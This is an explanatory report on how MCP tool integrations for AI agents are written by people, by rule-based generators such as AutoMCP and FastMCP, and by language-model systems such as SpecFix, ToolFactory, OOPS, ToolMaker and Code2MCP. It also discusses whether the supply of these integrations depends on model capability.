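# AI-generated tool integrations and the endogeneity of ecosystem growth

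## What a tool integration is, and what it means for its supply to be endogenous

A tool integration is software that connects an AI agent to an outside service, such as a calendar, a payment system or a code repository. An AI agent is a large language model that a developer has equipped with such integrations so that it can look things up and carry out actions as well as write text. For example, a model can draft an email on its own, but it needs an integration with a mail service to send it. Until recently, programmers wrote these integrations. Language models can now write them too, so the supply of integrations may depend on how capable the models are.

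Integrations matter because they limit what an agent can do. In *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute survey of some 177,000 published tools, Stein (2026) calls the set of actions open to an agent its "action space" and argues that the agent's tools define it. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the user's login, or a code-execution tool with the right access tokens. The dedicated Drive tool is a ready-made integration. With code execution, the agent can write an integration for the task, and with a browser, it can click through the same pages as a person without needing an integration.

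### From an API to a tool

An application programming interface (API) lets one program call another. A person searches GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, by typing into a search box, while a program sends a request to GitHub's API. This is a REST API, which means that programs call it by sending ordinary web requests to fixed addresses, called endpoints. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for search* documents one of them, `/search/repositories`, which finds repositories, the folders that hold each project's code and its history. The endpoint takes five parameters. Only `q` is required, and it holds the search words and qualifiers such as `language:assembly`. The other four set what the results are sorted by, the sort order, the number of results per page and the page number.

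Documentation of this sort is written for people, while an OpenAPI specification gives much the same facts in a fixed, machine-readable format. The specification is a file that lists an API's operations, their parameters, and how callers authenticate. In GitHub's specification, for example, the entry for repository search records that `q` is a required string and that `sort` accepts only four values.

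A tool is one function that an agent can call. It has a name, a description in plain language, and a parameter schema, which is a formal list of the inputs with their types and permitted values. The model reads all of this as text. A program that offers one or more tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for the messages that pass between agents and tools, is an MCP server. GitHub publishes an official one, and among its tools is `search_repositories`. Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2026), in *From REST to MCP*, set this tool beside the matching entry in GitHub's OpenAPI specification and found that names, types and options carry over almost word for word. The differences are small, as the documentation that GitHub (2026) supplies with version 1.4.0 of the server confirms:

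| Endpoint parameter | Tool parameter | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| `q` | `query` | Search words and qualifiers; compulsory |
| `sort` | `sort` | Stars, forks, help-wanted issues or last update; best match if empty |
| `order` | `order` | Ascending or descending |
| `per_page` | `perPage` | Results per page, at most 100 |
| `page` | `page` | Page number |
| (none) | `minimal_output` | Short or full records; short by default |

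The definition is paired with a handler, the code that runs when an agent calls the tool. Here the handler passes the inputs to GitHub's API and returns the response. Code that passes a tool call to an existing API with little added logic is called a wrapper. In this case, the added logic is the `minimal_output` option. Without it, the model would have to read the full record of each repository, which has dozens of fields, most of them addresses of related pages.

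### The path of one request

Suppose a user types "Find me the most popular Tetris games written in assembly" into a chat application. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) uses "host" for the application, "client" for the component inside it that maintains a connection to another program, and "server" for that other program.

To find out which tools exist, the client first sends the server a `tools/list` message. It receives the tools' names, descriptions and schemas, which the host gives the model together with the user's sentence. The client need not request the list every time. Under the current version of the standard, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released on 28 July, the server's reply specifies how long the client may keep its copy.

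A language model produces text and cannot send a web request on its own. What it produces at this point is a short structured passage that names a tool and fills in the inputs. The client turns the passage into a message to the server. Without the fields that identify the client and the protocol version, the message looks like this:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_repositories",
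            "arguments": {"query": "tetris language:assembly",
                          "sort": "stars",
                          "order": "desc"}}}
```

The handler on the server translates the message into a web request to GitHub's API:

```
GET /search/repositories?q=tetris+language:assembly&sort=stars&order=desc
```

The server attaches the access token that the user supplied during setup, which identifies the user to GitHub. Users can search public repositories without a token, but GitHub then allows ten searches a minute instead of thirty. The API returns the number of matches and a record for each repository. The server shortens the records and sends them to the client, the host adds them to the text the model reads, and the model writes an answer for the user.

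Most of this path is ordinary software. The model picks the tool, turns "most popular" into a sort by stars (the marks of approval that GitHub users give to projects), and puts the result into words. Whoever writes the integration has to account for rules that the type "text" doesn't express. For example, GitHub's API rejects a query that has more than 256 characters, not counting operators and qualifiers, or more than five AND, OR or NOT operators. In GitHub's server, the description of the `query` input includes the 256-character limit for code search but not for repository search. A programmer or a model that writes such a tool from scratch has to find these rules in the documentation and decide how to handle them.

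### Why a shared protocol changes the count

The search tool does not need a shared standard. Developers connected models to services before MCP, but each maker of an AI application had its own format, so an integration written for one application didn't work in another. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* gives an example in which five AI clients that each need to reach ten systems require fifty separate integrations, each with its own login procedure and failure modes. In general, M applications and N services require M times N integrations. If every application and service follows one protocol, each implements it only once, and the total falls to M plus N, or fifteen in the example.

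Adding an eleventh service requires five more integrations without the protocol, but only one new server with it. That server works with all five applications and any others that adopt the protocol later.

The idea is older than AI agents. Code editors once needed a separate plug-in for every programming language, and *What is LSP?* describes Microsoft's Language Server Protocol as the same kind of reduction, from m-times-n to m-plus-n. David Soria Parra, who created MCP with Justin Spahr-Summers at the AI company Anthropic, used the same terms in Stack Overflow's *No need for Ctrl C when you have MCP* (2026), where he traced the protocol to his frustration at copying material in and out of prompts by hand. Anthropic introduced MCP on 25 November 2024 in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted it in early 2025, according to *A2ABreak* (2026), a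 security analysis of a related protocol, and in December 2025 Anthropic donated it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects.

M plus N counts programs but doesn't measure the hours that go into each. According to the Model Context Protocol project, implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization, which establishes what a given user's agent may do. A common message format does not remove that work. The protocol also doesn't change N. Each service still needs a server, and the remaining question is who or what writes it.

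Integration supply means the stock of working integrations available to agents and the rate at which new ones arrive. Measured supply depends heavily on the unit counted. GitHub's REST API has more than 600 operations, while its official MCP server had 51 tools when Mastouri and colleagues looked at it. That server adds one to a count of servers and 51 to a count of tools, but neither count measures how much of the API an agent can use.

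### Exogenous and endogenous

Economists call an input to a forecast an exogenous driver if the forecaster sets its values from outside the model, and an endogenous driver if its values depend on other variables in the model.

A town plans to widen a congested road and wants to forecast journey times. The planner may project the number of cars from the past trend, say two per cent more each year, and calculate how long their journeys would take on the wider road. The number of cars is then exogenous, because the model takes it as given. But a faster road attracts people who used to take the train, so the number of cars depends partly on the widening. A planner who includes this response in the model makes traffic endogenous and will predict a smaller saving in time. "Exogenous" and "endogenous" describe how a model treats a quantity, so the same quantity can be exogenous in one model and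 endogenous in another.

A forecaster of AI agents faces the same choice about integrations when predicting deployed capability, which is what agents can accomplish in use, given both the model and its integrations. One option is to extrapolate the number of integrations from its past trend and combine the result with a separate forecast of model capability. This treats the number of integrations as exogenous, so a sudden jump in model capability doesn't change it. The other option is to derive the number from model capability, on the grounds that better models produce more integrations that work. A jump in model capability then raises deployed capability both directly and through the additional integrations, and a stall limits it in both ways. The usual measure of this link's strength is the elasticity of supply with respect to model capability, which is the percentage change in the supply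 of integrations that goes with a one per cent change in model capability. If this elasticity is zero, treating supply as exogenous makes the forecast no less accurate.

The remaining questions are whether model capability drives integration supply and whether accounting for that link would change a forecast.

Stein argues that when coding agents build tools for other agents, human developers no longer limit how fast tools multiply. The idea dates from the protocol's launch, when Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* described Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a current model, as "adept at quickly building MCP server implementations", though it offered no measurement. Stein's argument is likewise an inference about what would follow if agents built the tools. Estimating the size of the effect requires evidence on who writes the tools and what they would otherwise have cost to build.

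If model capability and the number of integrations rise together, that doesn't show that AI-written integrations are driving the growth. Models improved in the same months that MCP appeared and large companies adopted it, and a new standard gives human programmers a reason to write integrations regardless of what models can do. Better models could also increase supply without writing any code, by making agents more useful, so that more people want to connect their services to them and companies pay programmers to do it. Supply would then be endogenous through demand. A forecaster would want to distinguish this from AI authorship, because programmers' time still limits the pace when people write the integrations.

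Capability might drive the supply of integrations without changing the forecast. A trend fitted to past counts already includes whatever capability contributed to them. As long as capability grows at its past pace and its link to supply stays the same, extending the trend and deriving supply from capability should give similar forecasts. The forecasts differ when capability growth speeds up or stalls. Even then, deployed capability may not be affected, for instance if the additional integrations duplicate existing servers or connect services that nobody needs an agent to use.

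### Automatic generation without a language model

Some machine-made integrations do not depend on model capability, because their generators follow fixed rules. Swagger Codegen and OpenAPI Generator, which Mastouri and colleagues cite as precedents, compile an OpenAPI specification into code for calling the API. FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers, can turn each endpoint in a specification into one tool. This kind of conversion needs no language model. The same specification produces the same server however capable current models are, and the quality of the specification limits the result. A rule-based generator may add a great deal to supply, but the addition is exogenous with respect to model capability.

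ToolFactory, a system that Mastouri and colleagues discuss for comparison, instead uses a language model to build wrappers from documentation in ordinary prose, where no fixed rule can identify which sentence describes a required input. Its success depends on how well the model understands the documentation, so a better model should produce more working wrappers.

Mixed cases are common enough to need care. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Now Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Uber runs a system that crawls internal files, translates the company's service endpoints into MCP tools, and has a language model write the descriptions. The tools would presumably still exist with a weaker model, but if its descriptions were worse, agents might choose among the tools less reliably.

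We can sort such cases by asking whether the same job would still produce a working integration with a weaker model or no model, and at what cost. Traces of a coding agent in a server's repository are not enough alone to answer this, because the agent may only have run a converter that a programmer could have run instead.

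## Generating an MCP server from an OpenAPI specification

An OpenAPI specification contains most of the information an MCP server needs. An operation's name can serve as the tool's name, its summary as the description and its parameters as the schema, while its address and method determine the web request that the handler sends. A program can therefore build a server by applying fixed rules to each operation. Mastouri and colleagues wrote such a program, AutoMCP, and tested it on 77 APIs, first without a language model and then with one that repaired faulty specifications. The difference between the two results is a rough measure of how much a model adds when a specification exists.

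Programmers who write MCP servers by hand also mostly translate REST APIs into tools. In a sample of 114 servers from Anthropic's official catalogue, Mastouri and colleagues found that 87 do all their work through the vendor's REST API, and in 80 of those the tools only pass calls on. The other seven add logic. Bright Data's server, for instance, has a tool that downloads a web page and then uses a language model to extract data from it. Another 14 servers use a REST API for some of their tools, and 13 don't use one, in several cases because they connect straight to a database. A generator that reads OpenAPI files would have no API description to read for those 13.

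### How AutoMCP builds a server

AutoMCP is a compiler that translates an OpenAPI specification into a Python program in five phases.

In the first phase, AutoMCP reads the file and identifies its OpenAPI version. It also finds the base URL, the part of the address that all the operations share. Version 2.0 files split this address over three fields, which AutoMCP joins. Version 3.0 files contain a list of servers, and AutoMCP takes the first.

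In the second phase, AutoMCP puts the specification into a uniform format. To avoid repetition, providers define a shared record once and refer to it in each operation that uses it. AutoMCP replaces every reference with the full definition so that it can process each operation separately. It also corrects some common errors, such as two operations with the same identifier, and stops if the file is malformed.

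Third, the specification should state how callers authenticate, whether with an API key, a username and password, an access token or OAuth 2.0. AutoMCP adds a blank line for each secret to a settings file, which the user fills in. With OAuth 2.0, the user logs in on a web page and the service then issues a token, so AutoMCP also generates a small login program that fetches the token and stores it in the settings file.

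In the fourth phase, AutoMCP loops over all operations. For each one, it collects the parameters, changes any names that Python would reject, and writes a handler and a schema, which it registers as a tool. In the fifth phase, it saves the server, the settings file and, if there is one, the login program.

Mastouri and colleagues illustrate the result with Trello, a service for organising tasks as cards on a board. Trello's specification lists 255 operations, so the generated server has 255 tools. Callers identify themselves with a key and a token, and the settings file accordingly has two blanks, `TRELLO_API_KEY` and `TRELLO_API_TOKEN`. A simplified handler for creating a card, with only two of its inputs, would look like this:

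```python
@mcp.tool(description="Create a new card")
def create_card(idList: str, name: str):
    response = requests.post(
        BASE_URL + "/cards",
        params={"idList": idList,
                "name": name,
                "key": os.environ["TRELLO_API_KEY"],
                "token": os.environ["TRELLO_API_TOKEN"]})
    return response.json()
```

Every part of this comes from the specification or from a template that is the same for all APIs. The user then adds a few lines to the settings of Claude's desktop application that give the server's location. When the user asks for a bug card in Trello, Claude calls `create_card`, and the request takes the same path as the GitHub search described earlier. AutoMCP generated the tool without a language model, which is involved only when someone uses the tool.

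### Other rule-based generators

AutoMCP is a research prototype, but several finished products do the same job. The best documented is FastMCP, which converts a specification with a single function call. It names each tool after the operation's identifier, cut to 56 characters, and appends a number if two names collide. Developers can exclude endpoints by address, method or tag, for example everything under an administration path. Unlike AutoMCP, FastMCP leaves the developer to set up authentication.

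*10 MCP Server Generators Compared* (Doerrfeld, 2026) appeared on the blog of Zuplo, which sells one of the ten products, so it is more reliable as evidence that generators are common than as a guide to choosing one. The Stainless generator gives the agent one tool for running code and another for searching the documentation, while most of the others give it one tool per API operation.

Rule-based conversion also works at the scale of a large cloud provider. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a gateway at Alibaba Cloud that sits between agents and the company's existing APIs and compiles each operation into exactly one tool. They checked it on roughly ten thousand operations from 315 Alibaba products. Converting one 16.7-megabyte specification into 1,334 tools took 2.75 seconds. A language model is used only when a specification has too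 little descriptive text. It adds the text in advance, so the gateway itself still runs on fixed rules.

Researchers use the same method when they need many tools quickly. For a benchmark of general-purpose agents, *TheMCPCompany* (2025) converted the APIs of Microsoft's Azure cloud, the code-hosting service GitLab and the chat service RocketChat into servers with one tool per endpoint. Two other services, Plane and ownCloud, had no comprehensive REST API to convert.

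Some makers of these generators warn against relying on them. FastMCP's developers recommend automatic conversion for prototypes because, they say, models perform significantly better with servers that someone has designed and pruned. mcp-use's *OpenAPI -> MCP*, the manual for a similar generator, likewise advises against converting a production API without review. These warnings concern how well a model can use the tools, whereas AutoMCP's test measures whether the tools work at all.

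### The test on 77 APIs

The 77 specifications describe 8,890 operations, too many to try by hand, so Mastouri and colleagues sampled 2,190. An earlier version of their paper, from July 2025, covered 50 APIs and describes how they drew the sample. They tried every operation in APIs with 20 or fewer. In larger APIs, they grouped the operations by the first part of the address, such as `/users`, and within each group preferred operations that added a new request method, authentication scheme or way of passing parameters. They left out operations that required a paid subscription or credentials restricted to one region.

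A tester then asked Claude, in a short prompt, to call one particular tool with valid inputs. The call counted as a success only if the tool loaded in Claude without error, the API returned a success code, and the operation did what it was supposed to do. To check the operation, the tester looked at the result or made a second call, for instance listing all tasks to see whether a newly created one was there. The tester counted every failure except those caused only by a missing earlier step, such as adding a card to a board that did not exist yet. In those cases, the tester supplied the step and tried again.

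Because the prompt named the tool, the result does not measure how well an agent can find the right tool among hundreds. The sample also includes only APIs with a public specification, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of all services a generator could reach.

Of the 2,190 calls, 1,666 succeeded, or 76 per cent. All 524 failures came from 18 of the 77 APIs, and for 15 of those 18, every sampled call failed. The 15 include the payment service Stripe, with 151 failed calls, and GitHub, with 81. An API's operations share a base URL and usually a login method, so one wrong entry in the specification can break all of them.

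For this reason, the 76 per cent is a poor guide to any single API. For most APIs on this list, either everything works or nothing does. The overall rate also depends on how many calls each API contributed. If the testers had sampled ten Stripe operations instead of 151, with the same outcome, the success rate would have been 81 per cent.

### Five kinds of defect

All the failures that Mastouri and colleagues traced came from differences between the specification and the running API. They sorted the defects into five classes and could illustrate each with a correction of a line or two. The API counts for the classes add up to more than 18 because some specifications had several defects.

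| Defect | APIs | Example | Corrected line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Missing or wrong security scheme | 8 | Apaleo's file lacks the address that issues access tokens | `tokenUrl:` added, with that address |
| B. Unusable base URL | 7 | ADP's file has a placeholder, `service-root`, where the address belongs | `url:` now holds the full address of `api.adp.com` |
| C. Header or token prefix missing from the file | 5 | Notion requires every request to name an API version | `name: Notion-Version` added as a required header |
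| D. Wrong parameter type | 1 | GitLab's file declares a project's ID as a whole number, but the API treats it as text | `type: string` replaces `type: integer` |
| E. Missing or wrong login rule for single operations | 2 | Notion's file marks operations as public that need a login | `security: []` deleted |

GitHub's specification contained no security scheme, the simplest form of the most common defect. AutoMCP therefore generated handlers that sent no credentials, and GitHub rejected their requests. Users had already reported the omission on the specification's public issue page, and one had proposed the fix that the researchers adopted.

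The Notion header shows why better rules would not solve the problem. A header is a labelled line sent with a web request, and Notion expects one with a version date such as 2022-06-28. Notion explains this in its developer documentation but not in the specification, so a compiler that reads only the specification cannot find the requirement, and a person or another program has to read the documentation.

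### Repair with a language model

SpecFix does this reading. It takes the specification and, optionally, the address of the provider's documentation. It first uses fixed rules to compare the two and flag apparent mismatches. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, then reviews each mismatch and writes the smallest patch that would remove each one it confirms. SpecFix applies the patches, changes nothing else in the file, and saves a list of its changes. AutoMCP then compiles the repaired file by the same rules as before.

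SpecFix looks only for defect classes A, B and C, which were present in 16 of the 18 faulty specifications. It found 19 of the 20 such defects in those files, missing a header or token prefix that appeared only in external documentation it could not read. Sixteen of its 19 patches were correct, and the other three contained details the model had made up. In two, it found no usable base URL in the documentation and inserted the non-working address `api.example.com`. In the third, it replaced a company's own identity header with a standard login scheme.

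Mastouri and colleagues report that 2,063 of 2,190 calls (94.2 per cent) succeeded after repair. Eleven of the 16 APIs recovered completely, including Stripe and GitHub. But SpecFix also caused ten sampled calls to fail across three APIs that had worked before, because it inferred from the documentation that certain public operations needed a login. The number of APIs that pass every call therefore rose by eight, from 59 to 67.

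The true success rate is probably a little lower than 94.2 per cent. The paper's results for individual APIs add up to 2,054 successes, nine fewer than the reported total. Nine is also the number of calls to Red Hat Insights, which the list shows as still failing. Neither total appears to account for the ten calls that SpecFix broke, and subtracting them as well would give a rate of 93.3 per cent. The correction hardly changes the size of the improvement, but more than half of the improvement comes from two APIs, Stripe and GitHub. The share of APIs that work completely, which rose from 77 to 87 per cent, better indicates how SpecFix would perform on an API outside the sample.

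The calls that still failed help to show what a better model could add. In the July 2025 version of the paper, which did not include SpecFix, one of the researchers corrected each faulty specification by hand. That test already included four of the seven APIs on which SpecFix failed.

| API | Calls still failing | Reason | Result of repair by hand, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai | 73 | Header or token prefix not found | 73 of 73 calls work |
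| Notion | 18 | Class E, which SpecFix does not address | 19 of 19 |
| VictoriaMetrics | 16 | Invented base URL | Not in the test |
| Milvus | 10 | Invented base URL | Not in the test |
| Red Hat Insights | 9 | Wrong login scheme | Not in the test |
| OpenRouteService | 6 | Class E | 7 of 8 |
| GitLab | 4 | Class D, which SpecFix does not address | 23 of 23 |

If the old corrections still apply, a person could have repaired 100 of these 136 calls. A stronger model with the same documentation might also manage it if someone extended SpecFix to classes D and E. The invented base URLs are harder to fix because customers can run the VictoriaMetrics and Milvus databases on their own computers, in which case the address depends on the customer and cannot be in the documentation. A better model would leave the entry blank and ask the user, which is more useful than giving a false address but still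 requires a person to act.

Repairing the specifications by hand took little editing. In the July 2025 test, the researcher changed 174 lines across nine specifications, and successful calls rose from 783 to 1,022 out of 1,023. OpenRouteService accounted for 102 of those lines because its file was missing the API key on most operations. The other eight averaged nine lines each. Finding the lines to change was presumably most of the work, but the paper does not report how long that took.

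### Filtering and merging the tools

A repaired specification can still produce a server with too many tools. GitHub's specification describes 1,114 operations, and models choose less accurately among that many tools. AutoMCP therefore has two optional steps that shorten the list of operations before it generates code.

The first step removes operations of kinds that vendors rarely include in their own servers. Mastouri and colleagues compared 42 official servers with the corresponding specifications and calculated how often vendors left out each kind of operation. They did this in two ways, as an average over the APIs and as a share of all operations taken together. If a kind of operation was in the top quarter by either measure, they marked it for removal. Six kinds qualified:

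- operations for authentication
- operations for authorization
- settings and configuration
- user management
- operations that providers have marked as outdated
- operations that delete things

An operation can belong to several kinds, and AutoMCP drops it only if all of its kinds are on the list. This step also uses GPT-4.1, which sorts operations into subject categories by the tags in the specification. Filtering cut the number of tools across the 77 APIs from 8,890 to 7,254.

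In the second step, AutoMCP merges pairs of operations that read the same data. Many APIs have one endpoint that lists all items, such as `GET /items`, and another that fetches one, `GET /items/{id}`. AutoMCP turns them into one tool with an optional `id` input, which returns the item if the agent supplies an ID and the list if it doesn't. This step uses no model, since the pairs are recognisable from their addresses. It removed another 486 tools, leaving 6,768, 24 per cent fewer than at the start. The median API went from 73 tools to 49. 232 of the merged endpoints were tested in both modes, and all behaved as before.

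Merging reduces the number of tools without changing what an agent can do, while filtering removes abilities that some users want, such as deleting a record. A lower tool count therefore may or may not mean a loss of function. Together, the two steps remove 325 of GitHub's tools and leave 789, which is still far from the vendor's own selection. GitHub's server covered 73 endpoints in the July 2025 version's count. Mastouri and colleagues acknowledge that narrowing the set further would probably require judgement about what users are trying to do, and they leave that to future work. Model capability could matter more for that task than it does for repair.

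### How much of this supply depends on model capability

AutoMCP's baseline would produce the same integrations with a weaker model or none, because no language model helped write the servers. In the experiment, Claude called the tools and GPT-4 proposed an order for the calls. The 1,666 successful calls would also have succeeded with servers generated before capable language models existed, if MCP had existed then.

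The number of working tools that comes from specifications is the product of two factors:

working tools = operations that specifications describe × share of those operations whose tools work

Model-based repair raises the second factor, the share of tools that work. In this sample, the share was 76 per cent without a model and about 94 per cent with GPT-4.1, which amounts to 24 per cent more working tools. Perfect repair would bring the share to 100 per cent, or 31 per cent more working tools than the baseline. So however capable models become, repair cannot add more than about a third to the supply of working tools from specifications like these. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, already achieved most of that gain.

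These figures don't give an elasticity because Mastouri and colleagues tried only one model, and an estimate would require several models of different strength to do the same repairs. They also show that a person can make the repairs. If a provider or user would have corrected the file anyway, the model only saves some hours of reading. It adds an integration only if nobody would have corrected the file, which is more likely for a small, little-used API than for Stripe.

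The first factor is potentially much larger. Li and colleagues compare the roughly ten thousand servers in the MCP community registry with the 1,275,568 valid specifications that a survey called APIstic had collected from public sources by January 2024. The two counts are not strictly comparable, since some specifications may describe services that no longer run, and several may describe the same service. Even so, the gap is about a hundredfold, and free converters have been able to turn specifications into servers within seconds. If writing code had been the main obstacle, these converters should have closed much of the gap without language models. Either few people want most of these integrations or something other than code holds them back, such as the need for credentials.

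*DADL* (2026), which proposes describing tools without a separate server for each API, objects that a server generated from an OpenAPI specification takes as much effort to deploy as a handwritten one, has as many software dependencies and uses as much of the model's context. *HarnessAPI* (2026) adds that a generated server can stop matching its API over time.

The supply of servers from existing specifications is therefore nearly exogenous to model capability. It depends mainly on how many providers publish a specification and how carefully they maintain it. AI could change both, since a company that wants agents to use its service has a new reason to publish a specification or correct an existing one. Supply would then be endogenous through demand. Ably, a messaging service, may be an example. Its specification failed all 11 sampled calls in the July 2025 test but passed all 11 in the later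 version of the paper without any repair by SpecFix, possibly because Ably had corrected the file in the meantime.

Models can also affect the first factor directly, by writing integrations for services that have no specification. A rule-based compiler cannot write these integrations, no matter how good the services' prose documentation is.

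## Writing integrations from documentation and source code

Many services have an API but no usable OpenAPI specification. Some describe the API in prose on a web page, and for others programmers have to work it out from the code. A lot of scientific software has no web API, only a repository that researchers download and run. Existing systems use language models to turn documentation into tools, source code into a specification, or a whole repository into an MCP server. A few papers compare how well one system works with different models.

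### From prose documentation to a tool

*ToolFactory* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits the job into two steps. A language model reads the documentation and fills in a record with fixed fields for each endpoint's address, request method and parameters, including example parameter values where the page gives them. A script then uses fixed rules to turn the record into a Python function, much as AutoMCP compiles a specification. It can also export the record as an OpenAPI file.

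One of their examples is a page about the Pokémon TCG API, which supplies data on trading cards. Most of the page consists of publicity, contact details and links for donations. The useful part invites developers to "perform advanced search queries with a familiar Lucene-like syntax", lists some things they can search by, and gives one sample request:

```
GET api.pokemontcg.io/v2/cards?q=name:gardevoir (subtypes:mega OR subtypes:vmax)
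```

Lucene is a search library whose queries pair a field with a value, as in `name:gardevoir`. The sample states the request method, GET. To complete the rest of the record, the model has to make an inference for every field:

| Field | Value in the record | What the model must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Search Cards | This passage, unlike the rest of the page, describes something a program can do |
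| Address | `api.pokemontcg.io/v2/cards` | The part before the question mark stays the same in every request |
| Parameter | `q`, of type text | The prose about searching explains the letter `q`, which appears only in the sample |
| Required or optional | Required | The page doesn't say, but a search normally needs a query |
| Example value | `name:gardevoir` | The first part of the sample is a complete query on its own |
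| Headers | None | The page offers accounts for higher rate limits, so requests presumably work without a key |
| Other parameters | None | The page mentions none, though it refers readers to fuller documentation elsewhere |

From this record, the script writes a function. In simplified form, with `API_URL` standing for the address, it looks like this:

```python
def search_cards(q=None):
    assert q is not None, "Missing required parameter: q"
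    response = requests.get(API_URL, params={"q": q})
    if response.status_code != 200:
        response = requests.get(API_URL)
    return response
```

An agent can call `search_cards` once a developer registers it as a tool. Some wrong inferences would do little harm. If `q` is optional, the agent just has to supply a query every time. But if the fuller documentation describes a page-number parameter, the agent cannot request a second page of results.

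The two lines before `return` can cause a different problem. They retry a failed request without its parameters, in case the API rejected an unnecessary parameter. If this API accepts requests without a query, a badly formed search would return unrelated cards with a success code, and an agent might mistake them for matches.

To test the system, Ni and colleagues collected 167 documents that describe 744 endpoints. They classified only 24 of the documents as fully organised. They chose APIs that need no login, so the test leaves out the most common defect that Mastouri and colleagues found in specifications. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, filled in a reference record for each document, and human experts checked the records.

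Ni and colleagues then adapted Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to the task. They left the model unchanged and trained only a prefix of 20 artificial tokens, which replaces the written instructions. They tested the result, APILlama, on 34 documents with 117 endpoints held out from training. A tool passed if a call with the example values returned a success code and GPT-4o judged that the response was neither empty nor an error message.

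APILlama's records led to 26 working tools, and those from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, led to 25 when the researchers forced its output into the record's format. Even the reference records led to only 50. Of the 60 reference-tool failures that Ni and colleagues classify, 23 involved an abnormal server response and 24 involved a missing or wrong example value for a parameter. Some of those 24 tools might work once an agent supplies a real value, so the test probably understates how many are usable.

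A second experiment suggests that better reading would not supply all the missing values. Ni and colleagues took 92 working tools for databases of glycans, which are chains of sugar molecules, and deleted the example values. Borrowing values from similar parameters in other verified tools made 33 of the 92 work again. GPT-4o, with up to ten guesses per tool, restored 17. A database identifier such as G00048MO is hard to guess if the documentation just calls it an "ID".

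### From source code to a specification

Some systems generate only a specification and leave a compiler to turn it into a tool. *SpeCrawler* (2024) describes an early one, which combines fixed rules with language models to convert online documentation into an OpenAPI file. *OOPS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the service's source code instead. Code shows what the service actually does, including details that its documentation omits, but those details may be scattered across files. For example, one file might pass every request whose address begins with `/a` to a second file. The second passes those that continue with `/c` to a third, which handles a POST request to `/f`. No single file contains the full address, `/a/c/f`, and the whole repository may be too large for a model to read at once.

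In OOPS, an agent first browses the repository to identify the programming language and the web framework, the library the developers used to build the API. A model then goes through the files one by one and lists each piece of an address with the code that handles it. If that code is in another file, an agent searches for the file, and OOPS records the link in a dependency graph. OOPS can then follow these links to show the model only the few files it needs to assemble one complete address.

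For each endpoint, the model then describes the request and the response separately. Fixed rules correct minor errors such as a stray comma. If the model refers to a definition that doesn't exist, OOPS sends the model the error message and asks for a correction. Finally, OOPS merges all the descriptions into one OpenAPI file.

Chen and colleagues tested OOPS on 12 APIs in five programming languages and eight frameworks. Two experts read the code and wrote the correct specification for each API. OOPS was scored against these specifications using F1, which combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of correct items that it listed, and has a maximum of 100. With GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, OOPS averaged 98.8 for endpoints, 97.2 for request parameters, 97.0 for responses and 92.3 for constraints such as a maximum length. Model fees averaged $0.41 per API.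 The model's training data may include the eight APIs with public code, but OOPS scored at least 99 for endpoints on each of the four private ones.

Several of the remaining errors arose because the model described what APIs usually do. One service reads the login username and password from the URL, but the model put them in the request body, where most services expect them. A tool compiled from that entry would probably fail. In other cases, the model listed the response code that good practice recommends, but the framework sends a different one by default.

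The three older programs that Chen and colleagues used for comparison contain no language model. They averaged only 57.3 for endpoints, but each was built for particular conditions, and one can discover only the endpoints that a service's website uses. The fairest comparison is with Respector, which analyses Java code with about 160 handwritten rules for two frameworks. On the four Java APIs, Respector averaged 97.5 for endpoints and OOPS 97.4, but for request parameters Respector averaged only 64.7 and OOPS 96.9. Fixed rules can already find the endpoints for popular frameworks. A model captures the details of each request better and also works with frameworks for which nobody has written rules.

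These scores measure agreement with the experts' specifications. Chen and colleagues didn't compile the files into tools and call them. Their published procedure also has no step for the login scheme or the base URL, the two most common defects in Mastouri and colleagues' test. The base URL may not be in the code at all. OOPS needs access to the source code, which for most commercial services only the provider has, so it would affect supply mainly by making it easier for providers to publish a specification.

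### From a repository or paper to a tool

Scientists often publish code with their papers, and much of it could be useful to an agent. The code usually isn't available as a running service, so the generator must install the software as well as write the tool. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolMaker, a system that does both. A user supplies a one-sentence description of the task, the address of the repository, and a list of inputs with an example value for each.

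ToolMaker installs the software in an isolated container, explores the code, makes a plan and writes a Python function. It runs the function on the example, and the model checks whether the output is plausible. If it isn't, the model diagnoses the error and rewrites the function, and ToolMaker tries again from a fresh copy of the installation. One tool, which trains a classifier on microscope images of tissue, took nine rounds of correction. In those rounds, the model found that the tool had to extract features from the images before training.

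The test has 15 tasks, most of them medical, and 124 unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a tool's output. ToolMaker had no access to these checks while it wrote the tools, and a tool counted as correct only if it passed all the checks for its task. With GPT-4o, ToolMaker built 12 correct tools at an average cost of $0.94. OpenHands, a general coding agent that had led a well-known benchmark for fixing software problems, built three with the same model. In seven of its 12 failures, the installation script crashed before the tool could run.

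ToolMaker's 80 per cent would probably not hold for repositories in general, because Wölflein and colleagues included only software that they could install themselves. The result also depends on the user's example. One protein tool failed when an input contained a special symbol that the example lacked. After the researchers added the symbol to the example and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed every test.

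In *Code2MCP*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2025) convert a whole repository into an MCP server and let the model choose which functions to offer. They tested the system on 50 repositories from ten scientific fields. A conversion succeeded if the system could rebuild the software environment, the server started, and at least three documented functions worked. Code2MCP converted 32 repositories (64 per cent). Eight of these needed its repair loop, in which separate agents run the tests, diagnose the errors and rewrite the code.

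In 12 of the 18 failures, Code2MCP could not install the right versions of everything the software depends on. Other repositories contained bugs, or consisted of loose scripts and graphical programs that are hard to present as tools. A better model might solve some of the installation problems, especially since these conversions used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, but it could do less about repositories that are mostly scripts.

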